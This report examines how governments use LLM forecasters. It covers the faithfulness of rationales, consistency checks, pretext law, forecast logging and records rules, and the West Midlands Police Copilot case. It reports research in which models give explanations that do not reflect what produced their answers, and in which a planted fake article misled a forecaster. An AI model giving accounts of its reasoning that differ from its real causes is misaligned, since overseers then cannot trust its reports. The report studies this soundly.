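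Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid some of these problems by testing whether an explanation helps to predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models short cases, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and collected their answers and explanations. Other models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors, and helped more than explanations written by other, stronger models. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men, explaining that swerving into four women would mean taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men, although its explanation had implied that it would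 not swerve.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), the study closest to the ministry's situation, tested a small forecasting model that reads news articles and returns an answer with a probability. For 354 questions, the researchers removed one article at a time. In 460 cases, this moved the probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those cases (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it does between repeat runs on identical articles, so a reader would have had no sign that the missing article mattered.

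The results were much better when the researchers added a fabricated article. The model was misled by the fake and openly cited it on 81% of 489 questions, and was misled without mentioning it on only 2.5%. A rationale thus seems fairly good at exposing a bad source that misled the system, but poor at showing how much each genuine source mattered. The measure of change was crude, though, because it compared the wording of the texts and could miss a small edit that altered the argument.

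Sarfati and colleagues also made a larger version of the model answer without reasoning first. It gave its usual answer on 67% of the main test questions, with nearly the same confidence, and reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. On most questions, the reasoning may have justified the answer more than it produced it. This may be less true of the leading forecasters, because they are built on much bigger models and their written steps determine what they search for, which affects the result.

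Even a faithful rationale would be weak evidence that a forecast is accurate. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 55,000 forecasts with rationales that people wrote in a tournament between 2011 and 2015. An LLM graded each rationale on 60 features, such as the use of past frequencies. The combined grade had a correlation of only 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast. On the subset that human raters also read, the correlation was 0.23 for the LLM's grades and 0.07 for the human ratings. The human raters favoured long rationales, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. The LLM's grades were better for identifying poor forecasters than for identifying the very best ones. An official could sensibly reject a forecast because its rationale is bad, but a good rationale is only a weak reason to accept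 one. LLM rationales may be even harder to judge, because nearly all of them are fluent.

### Five runs and no argument for 70%

Most of these experiments compare one explanation with one answer, but the ministry's 70% is an average of five runs, which returned 0.55, 0.60, 0.72, 0.80 and 0.83. The rationale for 0.55 might rest on the neighbour having banned exports in only about half of the years with poor rains. The rationale for 0.83 might rest on reading the minister's speech as effectively a ban. None of the five rationales was written for 0.70, and the immediate cause of that figure is the averaging.

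A different rule for combining the five runs would have changed the forecast. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) describes earlier work that compared several such rules, including the median and the geometric mean. For the rice forecast, the median is 0.72 and the geometric mean is 0.69, so the choice of rule makes little difference. The correction that pushes probabilities away from 0.5 matters more. With the exponent that Alur and colleagues use, the square root of 3, it would raise 0.70 to 0.81, which is higher than four of the five runs.

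The vendor could produce a matching text in several ways, none of them fully satisfactory:

- It could attach the rationale from the nearest run, at 0.72. This hides the run that thought a ban little better than a coin toss. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) also points out that similar probabilities can come from very different reasoning, so a nearby number is a poor basis for borrowing an argument.
- It could have an LLM write a new rationale for 0.70. The text would describe a weighing of the evidence that never took place.
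- It could have an LLM choose the best run and report that run's number and rationale together. When Alur and colleagues tried this, the chosen run was barely more accurate than one picked at random.
- It could publish the reasoning of a supervisor agent, the most accurate of the methods they compared, which leaves one text that argues for one number. But the system keeps the supervisor's figure only when the supervisor reports high confidence, and otherwise returns to the average. The correction then changes the number anyway.

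Presenting the 70% as an average is more honest. If five human advisers had given these figures, nobody would expect the ministry to find a sixth whose own estimate was exactly 70%. The official can explain that averaging has been more accurate than relying on one run, list the facts from the runs that her staff confirmed, and disclose the range. The committee can then ask whether she would still have bought the rice at 55%, which is a better question than why the system returned 70%. She can answer only if the ministry stored the separate runs.

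### What contradictory forecasts reveal

Officials can also look for faults by asking the system related questions and comparing the answers. They need no access to the model's workings and don't have to wait until December. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) derives ten such checks from the rules of probability. The simplest tests whether the chances of a ban and of no ban add up to 100%.

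Suppose the system forecasts a 70% chance of a ban and, when asked separately, a 40% chance of no ban. Someone could sell it a ticket for 70 cents that pays $1 if there is a ban, and another for 40 cents that pays $1 if there isn't. The seller collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever happens, for a guaranteed profit of 10 cents. Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by a guaranteed profit of this kind. They count a failure when the profit reaches roughly what a seller could make from someone who gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed this check on more than half of the questions.

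A harder check splits the forecast by something that would affect it, such as the coming harvest:

P(ban) = P(poor harvest) × P(ban if poor) + P(good harvest) × P(ban if good)

If the system puts the chance of a poor harvest at 50%, of a ban after a poor harvest at 80%, and of a ban after a good one at 30%, the chance of a ban should be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 55%. The system's direct answer was 70%, so at least one of its numbers is wrong. The check doesn't show which one, but it gives the official something specific to investigate, however persuasive the two pages are. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns against confusing this consistency between related forecasts with a coherent argument inside a single forecast.

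The best current models do well on this second check. *Latent Coherence* (Potash 2026) ran it on seven frontier models, using invented records, such as inspection logs, for which the true probabilities were known. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their own split calculations by less than two percentage points on average. Some other models had larger contradictions that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Rewording matters because a gap may well be noise if a system's answers range from 0.55 to 0.83 across runs. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, so people can use a gap to spot an unreliable answer before they know the truth.

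Passing the consistency checks proves much less than failing them. A system that answers 50% to every question passes several. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them consistent, accuracy did not reliably improve. Their consistency measures did correlate with accuracy across the models they tested, and one check on conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on one set of questions. But they tested few models, and better models tend to do better at everything. Training may link consistency and accuracy more directly, since *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites work in which training a model on the outcomes of forecasts also made it more consistent.

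These checks are most useful for forecasts whose outcomes become known late or never, including an agency's estimate of what would happen without its rule. An agency's opponents can also use them. A company could find a contradiction just by questioning the same system, and a documented contradiction is the kind of specific criticism that has led courts to reject agencies' models.

### When is a fluent explanation a pretext?

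Lawyers worry that a rationale written to order may conceal why the agency acted. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Commerce Secretary had added a citizenship question to the 2020 census, and his only stated reason was that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

The Court found that the evidence supported the Secretary's choice to add a citizenship question to the census. The Census Bureau had predicted that the question would cut responses from noncitizen households by 5.1%, and had recommended estimating citizenship with a statistical model that it had not yet built. The Secretary was free to weigh these predictions and disagree, because Congress had given the decision to him, not the Bureau. The same reasoning would let an official follow a machine forecast or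 depart from it, provided she gives her own reasons.

The Secretary lost because the reason he gave was not genuine. He had begun work on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was considering voting rights. His policy director did not know why the Secretary wanted the question, but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". Staff approached two other offices before the Secretary contacted the Attorney General himself. The Secretary's staff then helped draft the Justice Department's request. The Court concluded that the sole stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back.

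An LLM can do in seconds what the policy director did, which was to find a rationale for a decision already made. If a minister wanted to buy rice to please a supplier, and staff reworded the question until the forecaster returned 70% with a convincing rationale, this would closely resemble the census case, and the discarded prompts would be the best evidence of the resemblance. But the ruling is narrow. The U.S. Supreme Court said that agencies may have unstated reasons alongside their stated ones, and that courts should look into officials' thinking only after a strong showing of bad faith. Justice Thomas, dissenting on this point, objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the agency's sincerity.

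An official who relies on a forecast in good faith is not guilty of pretext merely because the model's written rationale differs from what produced the number. She comes closer to pretext if she ignored the two-page rationale, acted on the 70% forecast and the system's track record, and then published the two pages as her reasons. She can avoid this by stating her actual reasons: the system's results on earlier trade questions, the rainfall figures her staff confirmed, and the harm a rice shortage would cause.

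In *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), legal researcher Arvind Salem applies the idea of pretext to the model itself, since a model asked to explain its output may give reasons that it did not use. Like *Machine Rulemaking*, the essay raises concerns about forbidden factors, and it adds that one such as race could enter through social media posts in the training data. Salem argues that an agency relying on the output would then be relying on that factor too. This objection is serious for scores about individuals but weaker for a forecast about rice exports, where few statutes would restrict what a forecaster may consider.

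One possible remedy is to have the model reason step by step before it answers, rather than explain its answer afterward. In *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, Ping examines whether this could satisfy American administrative law. She thinks a government AI tool must use the evidence accurately, explain itself in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the result, and give explanations that match its actual reasoning. Step-by-step prompting helps with some of this, but she doubts that it will solve the problem. She notes that models sometimes begin reasoning correctly and then change direction at the last moment, and that the technique can make invented facts harder to detect. The experiment in which Sarfati and colleagues removed the reasoning supports her doubt by showing that writing the steps first does not ensure that they determine the answer.

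Ping bases her demand for matching explanations on *Chenery*. The demand seems right if an agency hands the decision to a model, since the model's reasons would then be the only ones available. It seems too strict when a forecast only informs an official's decision, because agencies have long taken advice from experts who could not fully explain how they reached their views.

### Are officials any better at explaining themselves?

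People also misreport the causes of their choices. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when explaining the choice, and almost all denied that it could have mattered. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found much the same in language models.

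Salem accepts that courts face this problem with human officials. The Environmental Protection Agency might let costs influence an air-quality standard, perhaps unconsciously, although the statute forbids it. Courts respond by policing the agency's procedure. He gives two reasons not to extend the same tolerance to AI. First, government has to rely on people but doesn't have to use AI. Second, officials work under safeguards that encourage candour, including oaths of office, whistleblower protections and freedom-of-information laws.

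The comparison with people does show that a rationale should not have to reveal the true cause of a forecast before anyone may use it. Human forecasters could not meet that standard either, and a ministry that gives up the machine will usually have to rely on one of them. Salem's safeguards also still apply to the official who uses the forecast, and they protect the public as long as she gives her own reason for acting and can be questioned about it.

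A model's rationale differs from an official's reasons because it commits nobody, and the next run may produce a different one. An official who tells the committee that she buys rice whenever the risk of a ban exceeds 60% has committed herself to that rule. If she refuses to buy at 75% next year, the committee can hold her to what she said, and she may lose her job. However, the ministry can run experiments on a model that it cannot run on an official. It can delete the trade minister's speech from the forecaster's sources, rerun the question 50 times and see how far the 70% forecast moves.

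## What must be recorded so that a forecast can be audited later?

The ministry can rerun the rice question without the trade minister's speech only while it still has the same model, instructions and documents. An audit office might not open the file until two years after the decision, and by then all of these may have changed. Without a record made at the time of the forecast, auditors will struggle to tell whether a strange forecast came from a poor system, a badly worded question or an official who picked the number she wanted.

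### Why an old forecast is hard to reproduce

Developers update their models and retire old versions, and a ministry that rents a model usually can't keep a copy. The record needs to include the scaffold around the model as well as the model's name, because the scaffold also affects performance. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the top five scaffolded bots in an autumn 2025 tournament beat their versions without scaffolds by 5 to 11 points per question. The underlying models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so a good scaffold improved scores by as much as roughly nine months of model progress.

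Even an unchanged system gives different answers to the same question. The five flood runs ranged from 0.22 to 0.54, so an auditor who reruns the question once and gets 0.41 learns very little. The UK Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), a guide to checking government analysis, accepts that methods with random steps won't reproduce exactly and requires only that repeated results be "as expected". The auditor needs the original five runs to know what results to expect.

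Web searches are harder to audit. An auditor who repeats the June search in December will find news of whether the river flooded in August, and some of the original pages will have changed or disappeared. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, measured the effect of such changes in PubMed, a database of medical literature. His program lists 20 research topics that it predicts will grow. When he reran it for the same date after adding several weeks of database updates, the list contained the same 20 topics, but eight were in different positions. News pages are probably less stable than PubMed.

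Prompts change too, often because someone improves the wording and saves over the old text. If an official deletes the word "severe" from the flood question, the probability should rise, and nobody reading the final prompt would know an earlier version existed.

### A log entry for the flood forecast

A forecast log stores these items when the system produces the forecast. The table shows an entry for the 30% flood forecast, with some details invented for the example.

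| Field | Entry | Later question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question and resolution criteria | Will the flow at the North Bridge gauge exceed 40,000 cubic metres per second before 30 September? If the gauge fails, the hydrology department's published estimate decides | What did the ministry ask, and could the answer be settled? |
| Time | 3 June, 09:40 to 09:52 | What could anyone have known by then? |
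| Model version and settings | Exact versions of the model and scaffold, randomness setting, search limits | Was this the system the ministry had tested? |
| Prompt | Full text, with the vendor's standing instructions and all earlier drafts | Did the wording push the answer up or down? |
| Retrieved documents | Saved copies of 64 pages, including an old report of a breached embankment | Was the evidence genuine and current? |
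| Every run | 0.22, 0.31, 0.35, 0.38 and 0.54, each with its rationale | How far did the runs disagree, and why? |
| Aggregation rule | Average of 0.36, which the supervisor agent left alone; correction with an exponent of 1.5 gives 0.30 | Where did a number come from that no run produced? |
| Human adjustment | None. A hydrologist proposed 25%; the director kept 30% and wrote down why | Who changed the forecast, or refused to? |
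| Decision taken | 9 June: the deputy minister approved the $4 million move. Threshold of 20%, set in April | Why was 30% high enough to act on? |
| Outcome | Peak flow of 31,000 on 14 August. Resolved "no" on 1 October, with a Brier score of 0.09 | How accurate is the system over many such questions? |

The entry for human adjustment should read "none" when nobody changed the forecast figure, because a blank could also mean that nobody filled in the form. The record should date the forecast and the decision separately, because six days of heavy rain between them would have been a reason to run the system again. Recording that the ministry set its threshold in April, before the forecast, shows that officials did not choose it to suit the result.

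Much of this is familiar to British analysts. The Government Analysis Function already recommends logging each decision, the reason for it, who made it and who signed it off. For repeated analyses, it tells reviewers to concentrate on version control and on the data and settings for each run. With an LLM forecaster, analysts mainly need to record the web pages and the separate runs as well.

Software can fill in the first seven fields, but people have to supply the other three, and the outcome arrives months later, when staff may have moved on. Even automatic scoring can go wrong. WorldMonitor, which publishes AI forecasts of political and economic events, promised that judged forecasts would keep their original probabilities. In October 2026 it disclosed that an audit had found some forecasts scored on a later probability and some counted twice. An auditor could find both errors by comparing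 the scores with the original entries, if nobody had overwritten those entries.

### Twenty versions of one question

A complete record of one forecast can still mislead if the agency hides the others. In the heating-oil example, the rule was worthwhile only if the chance of a shortage exceeded 70%. Suppose the Department of Energy asks 20 versions of the question, gets answers from 48% to 71% that average 60%, and truthfully reports that the system forecast 71% without mentioning the rest. The $35 million rule would avert expected losses of $35.5 million if the chance were 71%, but only $30 million if it were 60%, which is $5 million less than the rule costs.

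Chance alone could produce that figure. Suppose all 20 wordings mean the same thing and the answers vary randomly around 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.06. The highest of 20 such answers will, on average, be about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean:

0.60 + 1.87 × 0.06 ≈ 0.71

The 0.71 therefore deserves no more weight than the 0.48, which an opponent of the rule could cite just as selectively.

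Gracia measured how much a researcher can gain by picking the best of many attempts. In his historical test, choosing eligible topics at random would have found about 27 successes in 120 places on the lists. He then shuffled the outcomes 20,000 times, so that no method could have real skill, and kept the best-scoring method each time. The best method found as many as 47 successes by luck alone. In an earlier comparison, choosing a combination of methods after seeing the scores gave 88 successes, while the same procedure done blind gave 82.

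Agencies should therefore keep every forecast, including those they never use. Asking a question in several ways is good practice because it can expose contradictions, and some versions should be discarded. The department might have dropped the 0.48 forecast because that prompt named the wrong oil statistic. But it should have to show this, which it can do only if it kept the prompt. It could also choose one wording before running the system, or commit in advance to using the average of the forecasts.

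### Sealing a forecast with a hash

A ministry may have good reason to keep a forecast secret for a while. If it published a 70% chance of a rice export ban, the price of the rice it was about to buy might rise. It can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the forecast, which lets it prove later that the forecast existed without revealing it now.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. With the common function SHA-256, the string is 64 characters long. *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment* (2025), which describes a project to forecast the eruption of an undersea volcano, explains that changing even one character of a forecast produces a completely different hash. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the file. For the rice forecast, the procedure would be:

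1. The ministry saves the log entry in a file and adds a long random number, called a salt.
2. It computes the hash of the file and has an outside service timestamp it.
3. In December, after the question resolves, it publishes the file with the salt.
4. Anyone can compute the hash again and check that it matches.

A hashed forecast needs a secret salt because probabilities are easy to guess. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, stores each probability as a whole number from 0 to 10,000. If an agent hashed only its answer to a single question, a rival could hash all 10,001 possible answers and find the match within seconds. Each agent therefore adds a 32-byte salt before hashing.

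The timestamp must come from outside the ministry, which could backdate a page on its own website. In the forecasting journal Foresight, Vijay Jyotish proposes "Seal and Score", a five-step method for holding pundits to their predictions. It uses OpenTimestamps, an open-source protocol that anchors a hash of the forecast in the Bitcoin blockchain. The blockchain is a public ledger copied across many computers, and someone would have to rewrite it to backdate a forecast.

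A ministry that does not want to use Bitcoin could pay a timestamping company to sign the hash and the time. This is simpler, but everyone then has to trust the company. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) used a signed timestamp of this kind to show that the plan for an experiment existed 1 hour and 54 minutes before the public random number that assigned its conditions.

A hash proves only that a file existed by a certain time. As Gracia points out, it does not show that the forecast is right. It also does not show where the number came from, since an official could type 71% herself and seal it. The Department of Energy could also seal all 20 of its forecasts separately and reveal only the one it liked.

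Some practices make selective disclosure harder. *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2009) scheduled forecasts every six months and promised to reveal all of them, successful or not. Gracia leaves the seals of withdrawn lists in place and declares each withdrawal in a later sealed document. An agency could also number its entries and include the previous entry's hash in each one. Revealing entry 20 would then show that 19 others existed, and altering an entry would break the chain of hashes. None of these practices would reveal that an official had tried out questions on her own phone and logged only the one she liked.

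### What records law requires

In the United States, the Federal Records Act requires agencies to keep "adequate and proper documentation" of their decisions. *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued by the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) in August 2026, treats an AI output as a likely federal record if the agency saves it in its own system and uses it for official business. Relying on the output in a decision or sharing it with colleagues makes it more likely to count as a record. Research results that the agency never uses are likely not records, and officials may delete them.

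This leaves a gap where selective citation is most likely. The 0.71 would clearly be a record, but the department could call the other 19 forecasts unused research or "intermediary" records, which agencies may destroy once they have created the later document. An official who compares 20 answers and picks the highest seems to have used all 20, and NARA reminds agencies that their records must allow proper scrutiny by Congress. But each agency is mainly responsible for classifying its own material, and the files may be gone before anyone objects. Answers that remain only on the servers of a service such as ChatGPT may never count as "received" by the agency.

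British rules on access are broader. DCMS's *Code of Practice on the management of records* (2021) requires authorities to be able to establish who created information and when, and, if they no longer hold it, to explain why. In *Public Sector*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Clark (2025) confirmed that the code covers government use of LLMs and added that whether departments keep the information, and for how long, depends on the technology.

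*Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, from the UK's information regulator, the ICO, goes further. Anyone may request the prompts and outputs that officials generated for work, if the authority still holds them, and the authority must search any AI tool that stores past conversations. The authority should also move official material from the tool into its main records system. But if a chat tool deletes everything after 30 days and nobody has copied the other 19 forecasts, the authority can truthfully reply that it has nothing to release.

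The National Archives of Australia advises that the more a decision relies on AI, the stronger the need to keep prompts, source data and logs, though agencies may destroy unused research. The Queensland Government's *Artificial Intelligence and public records* requires the state's public bodies to document all interactions with generative AI, including prompts, responses and processing steps. That rule covers all 20 forecasts, but how long an agency keeps the records depends on its retention schedule.

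The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the bodies that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and providers must keep technical documentation for ten years. These duties start in December 2027 for the public-sector uses discussed earlier. They would not usually cover a flood forecast for a whole district.

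Six months is also a short time to keep a forecaster's logs. For the flood forecast of 3 June, the minimum period would end in early December, about two months after the question resolved. If the forecast had been for a year ahead, the logs could be deleted before anyone knew the outcome. The Act does require the period to suit the system's purpose, so a regulator could argue that logs should be kept until after the questions resolve. For most high-risk systems, however, the Act does not specifically require logs of details such as prompts, retrieved pages or separate runs.

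### How US intelligence analysts state likelihood and sources

Unlike most records laws, the rules of American intelligence agencies specify what a written forecast must contain. The National Intelligence University traces these rules partly to the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which expressed confidence without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required regular evaluation of intelligence reports, including how well they express uncertainty. The directive ICD 203 followed in 2007, and its current version is *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

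The directive assigns phrases to ranges of probability. "Unlikely" means 20% to 45%, "roughly even chance" means 45% to 55%, and "likely" means 55% to 80%. These phrases prevent some misunderstandings, but they are too coarse for many decisions. The flood, at 30%, is "unlikely", but moving the supplies is still worth the cost. In the heating-oil case, "likely" covers both 60%, where the rule fails, and 71%, where it passes. A log should therefore store the number even if the briefing uses the phrase.

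Analysts must also state the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the evidence in separate sentences. The ministry's briefing might say, "A severe flood is unlikely (30%). Confidence in this estimate is low because the system's five runs ranged from 22% to 54%." A minister who saw only the first sentence might think the estimate was more certain than it is.

ODNI requires reports to describe the quality of their sources, distinguish evidence from assumptions, and explain which sources matter most. Its separate directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers sources in more detail. Explaining which sources matter most is the hardest part for an LLM forecaster, because its rationale may not show this. The ministry could instead remove each main document in turn and log how much the forecast changes.

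Analysts must also explain why a judgment has changed since the last report, and whether new information or different reasoning caused the change. If the flood forecast falls from 30% in June to 18% in July, it may also be because the vendor has updated the model. Officials should be able to use the log to rule this out before they tell the minister that the danger has passed.

It is unclear how closely analysts follow the directive. A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief, who has written and edited thousands of assessments, says that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework for probabilities. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that someone needs to check whether reports follow a rule about wording.

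### Caputo's dossier, trigger and deference to audit

A forecast log describes one forecast. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that US agencies also keep a record of each AI system they rely on. He argues that courts can check whether an agency tested and monitored a complex model properly, even though they cannot judge whether the model is right. His proposals would require changes to the law.

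The first is a "Model and System Dossier", which an agency would compile when it adopted an AI system to make rules or decide individual cases. The dossier would join the administrative record. The table applies the dossier's nine elements to the heating-oil forecaster.

| Element | What the Department of Energy would document |
|---|---|
| Identity, scope and decision role | Whether the forecast advises officials or settles the matter, and how often officials depart from it |
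| Data provenance | What the department knows about the training data and search sources, including gaps |
| Performance evaluation | Error rates by subject, so that good election forecasts cannot hide poor energy forecasts |
| Stress testing | Whether a planted false article moves the forecast, and what the department did about it |
| Monitoring plan | How staff would notice falling accuracy, and how large a fall would prompt a review |
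| Explainability and traceability | Which rationales and citations are available, and their known weaknesses |
| Change log | Every change to the model, prompts, data sources or correction formula, with the reason |
| Governance | The official who owns the system, and who may authorise changes |
| Procurement and vendor limits | Audit rights, access to data, the ability to switch vendors, and what trade secrecy conceals |

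Caputo would require less documentation for lower-stakes systems. Opponents could challenge a rule by showing, for example, that the department never tested a known weakness. But his dossier would cover only rulemaking and decisions in individual cases, so it would not apply to decisions like moving supplies for the flood relief.

The second proposal, the "material-model-change trigger", deals with updates. An agency that had to consult the public about every small adjustment would soon stop improving its system, but a large update can change a rule in practice without changing its text. Caputo would ask whether the update significantly changes the outcomes, the factors behind them, the effects on different groups, or the system's basic structure. If it does, the agency would have to update the dossier, give public notice and explain the expected effects. He considers this lighter than full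 consultation, but he also argues that an update that alters the standard an agency applies has in effect amended the rule, so it should go through the ordinary amendment procedure. Agencies and their opponents would probably dispute which updates alter the standard.

To check an update to a forecaster, the agency could run the old and new versions on the same stored questions and documents. If the old version puts the chance of an oil shortage at 72% and the new one puts it at 64% across repeated runs, the update matters because the forecast has fallen below the 70% threshold. The test should use questions that haven't resolved, since the new model may have learned the answers to older ones during training. The agency would also need notice before the vendor switches versions, which the contract would have to guarantee. The trigger suits a rule that releases flood aid whenever a forecast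 passes 50% better than it suits the heating-oil rule, because an update changes who gets flood aid, while the heating-oil rule stays the same until the department reconsiders it.

Under the third proposal, "deference to audit", courts would presume that the technical part of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had compiled the dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent verification. Opponents could still win by identifying a specific flaw, as they have in cases about older models. Agencies would have their own audit units, but Caputo thinks these might miss the same problems as the teams they check. He would add outside auditors, such as the Government Accountability Office, and a central review of the systems with the greatest effects.

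This would give agencies a good reason to test their forecasters, but an audit of the system does not check how officials used it. A department that asked 20 versions of a question and cited the highest answer could still have a flawless dossier. Courts should therefore want to see the log of every forecast on the question before they defer.

### Paperwork, candour, storage and privacy

Caputo takes seriously the objection that audits would add to the paperwork that already slows government. He notes that changing one number, the US limit on fine-particle pollution, recently took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page preamble. His main reply is that an agency can reuse one audit across many decisions and automate much of the checking. He accepts that this is a prediction, and says that if the cost of audits rises as fast as the complexity of the systems, the dossier will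 become one more layer of paperwork and the proposal will fail.

Some early evidence suggests that software can help with auditing. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, translated California's food-aid rules into formal logic and tested the official explanations in 50 disputed cases. Their system found legal violations even in explanations that looked complete to human readers. A similar program could search forecast logs for missing runs or repeated rewordings, but it could not determine whether an official's stated reason was sincere.

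Logs may also make officials less candid. An official who expects her prompts to appear in a newspaper might not ask how likely the minister's favourite project is to fail, or might ask on her own phone, which would be worse than having no log. NARA treats rough notes that nobody shares or relies on as personal files, but a broad exemption for exploratory questions would let an agency run 20 forecasts and hide 19 of them. A better compromise is to keep every prompt and probability, leave out officials' private comments, and delay access to the log until after the decision. Auditors can use a hash to check that nobody altered the log in the meantime.

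The National Archives of Australia warns that excess records are expensive to store, make important documents harder to find, expose sensitive information for longer and slow down freedom-of-information requests. For forecasts, storage is probably the smallest of these problems. If the saved pages for one forecast take up 50 megabytes, 10,000 forecasts need 500 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Searching and securing the files would probably cost more than storing them.

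Privacy is a minor concern for the flood log, which contains few names, but a serious one for forecasts about individuals. A log of forecasts about whether visa applicants will overstay would hold their travel and family histories. DCMS notes that UK law requires authorities to destroy personal data they no longer need, with exceptions for archives and research. An immigration department could delete each applicant's documents once the time for appeals had passed and keep only the model version, the probability and the outcome. Auditors could still check the system's accuracy but could no longer rerun a case to find out why its forecast was wrong.

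## What are legislatures, auditors and the public told about AI inputs?

A ministry can keep a complete log of its flood forecast without telling anyone outside the ministry that the forecast exists. Litigants can sometimes force disclosure, but most decisions never reach a court. Legislators, auditors, journalists and people in the river districts depend on other channels, chiefly public registers of AI systems, parliamentary questions, freedom-of-information requests and audits. Registers are the easiest to consult, but they list the systems a government has and rarely record which decisions those systems influenced.

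### Registers list systems, not decisions

In April 2025 the White House budget office told US agencies, in memorandum M-25-21, to adopt AI faster and to publish a list of their uses every year. The 2025 list contains 3,611 uses, according to Caputo, and agencies classed 445 of them, about one in eight, as "high-impact". A use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects matters such as people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before using them, assess their impact and monitor them afterwards.

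In the heating-oil example, the Department of Energy's entry might describe an LLM tool for forecasting fuel stocks and name the vendor. A reader would not learn that the tool had put the chance of a shortage at 72%, or that a $35 million rule depended on that figure. The department might avoid the high-impact label by arguing that officials weighed several factors. The memorandum also exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from listing their individual uses.

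Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires more information about the role a tool plays. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that interact with the public directly. Departments must describe how people oversee these tools, but the records cover the usual process rather than individual decisions. The standard became mandatory for central government departments in 2024, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found that only 33 records were public by January 2025.

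Canadian departments must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a scored questionnaire, before they automate all or part of an administrative decision about a person or business. The score places the system at one of four levels, with stricter safeguards at higher levels, and the department publishes the result. Like the EU's rules, this requirement normally covers a forecast about a visa applicant but not one about flooding across a district.

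Caputo distinguishes two things outsiders need to understand about a government decision: the reasons for it and who was responsible for it. Registers help a little with responsibility, since an entry usually names the agency, but they hardly help with reasons. They fall furthest short for general-purpose chatbots, where one entry would cover every user and message. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* reports that Redbox, a chatbot built for British civil servants, had over 6,000 users sending 30,000 messages a week in summer 2025.

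AlgorithmWatch also cites the US tariffs of April 2025. Observers worked out the formula behind them and noticed that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch accepts that nobody can prove the connection. A register entry showing that trade officials had access to a chatbot would not prove it either, because the evidence would be in the officials' prompts.

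### What auditors have found

National audit offices can demand files that the public cannot see, and they have found government registers of AI systems unreliable. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office examined the inventories of 20 agencies, which listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the inventories. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems across 70 government organisations, of which only 5% were in the public register.

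Auditors can also test the systems. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that six failed its basic requirements. But an audit that starts from a list of systems will miss a chatbot that an official opened in a browser. An auditor could instead take 50 large spending decisions and ask what forecasts the officials saw before each one. This would be slower, but it would check the register of systems as well as the decisions.

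### West Midlands Police and the match that never happened

The best-documented case of an undisclosed AI input comes from English football policing. On 16 October 2025, a safety advisory group convened by Birmingham City Council decided that fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. The group followed the advice of West Midlands Police, who predicted disorder if the fans came. The police used AI to find some of the facts behind that prediction but not to make the prediction itself, so the case is only an analogy for machine forecasts.

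A letter to Parliament from the chief constable, Guildford (2026), traces the best-known error. On 5 September the force's intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to research when Maccabi had last played in Britain. The search produced a match against West Ham that never took place. The manager emailed the results that day to the silver commander, who was in charge of tactics, and presented them at a planning meeting on 17 September. The match then appeared in a report to the advisory group dated 23 October. Maccabi's last match in Britain was actually against Chelsea, as MPs heard from Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, who had attended it.

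The written report came a week after the ban, so it cannot have influenced the group's decision on 16 October. The chief inspector of constabulary's *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) found that the oral briefings before the ban were mostly accurate. But the group's chair intended to use the report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", and the ban stood. The chair had also received AI material earlier, in a police letter of 10 October. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that the letter contained questionable claims, some of them from an AI search.

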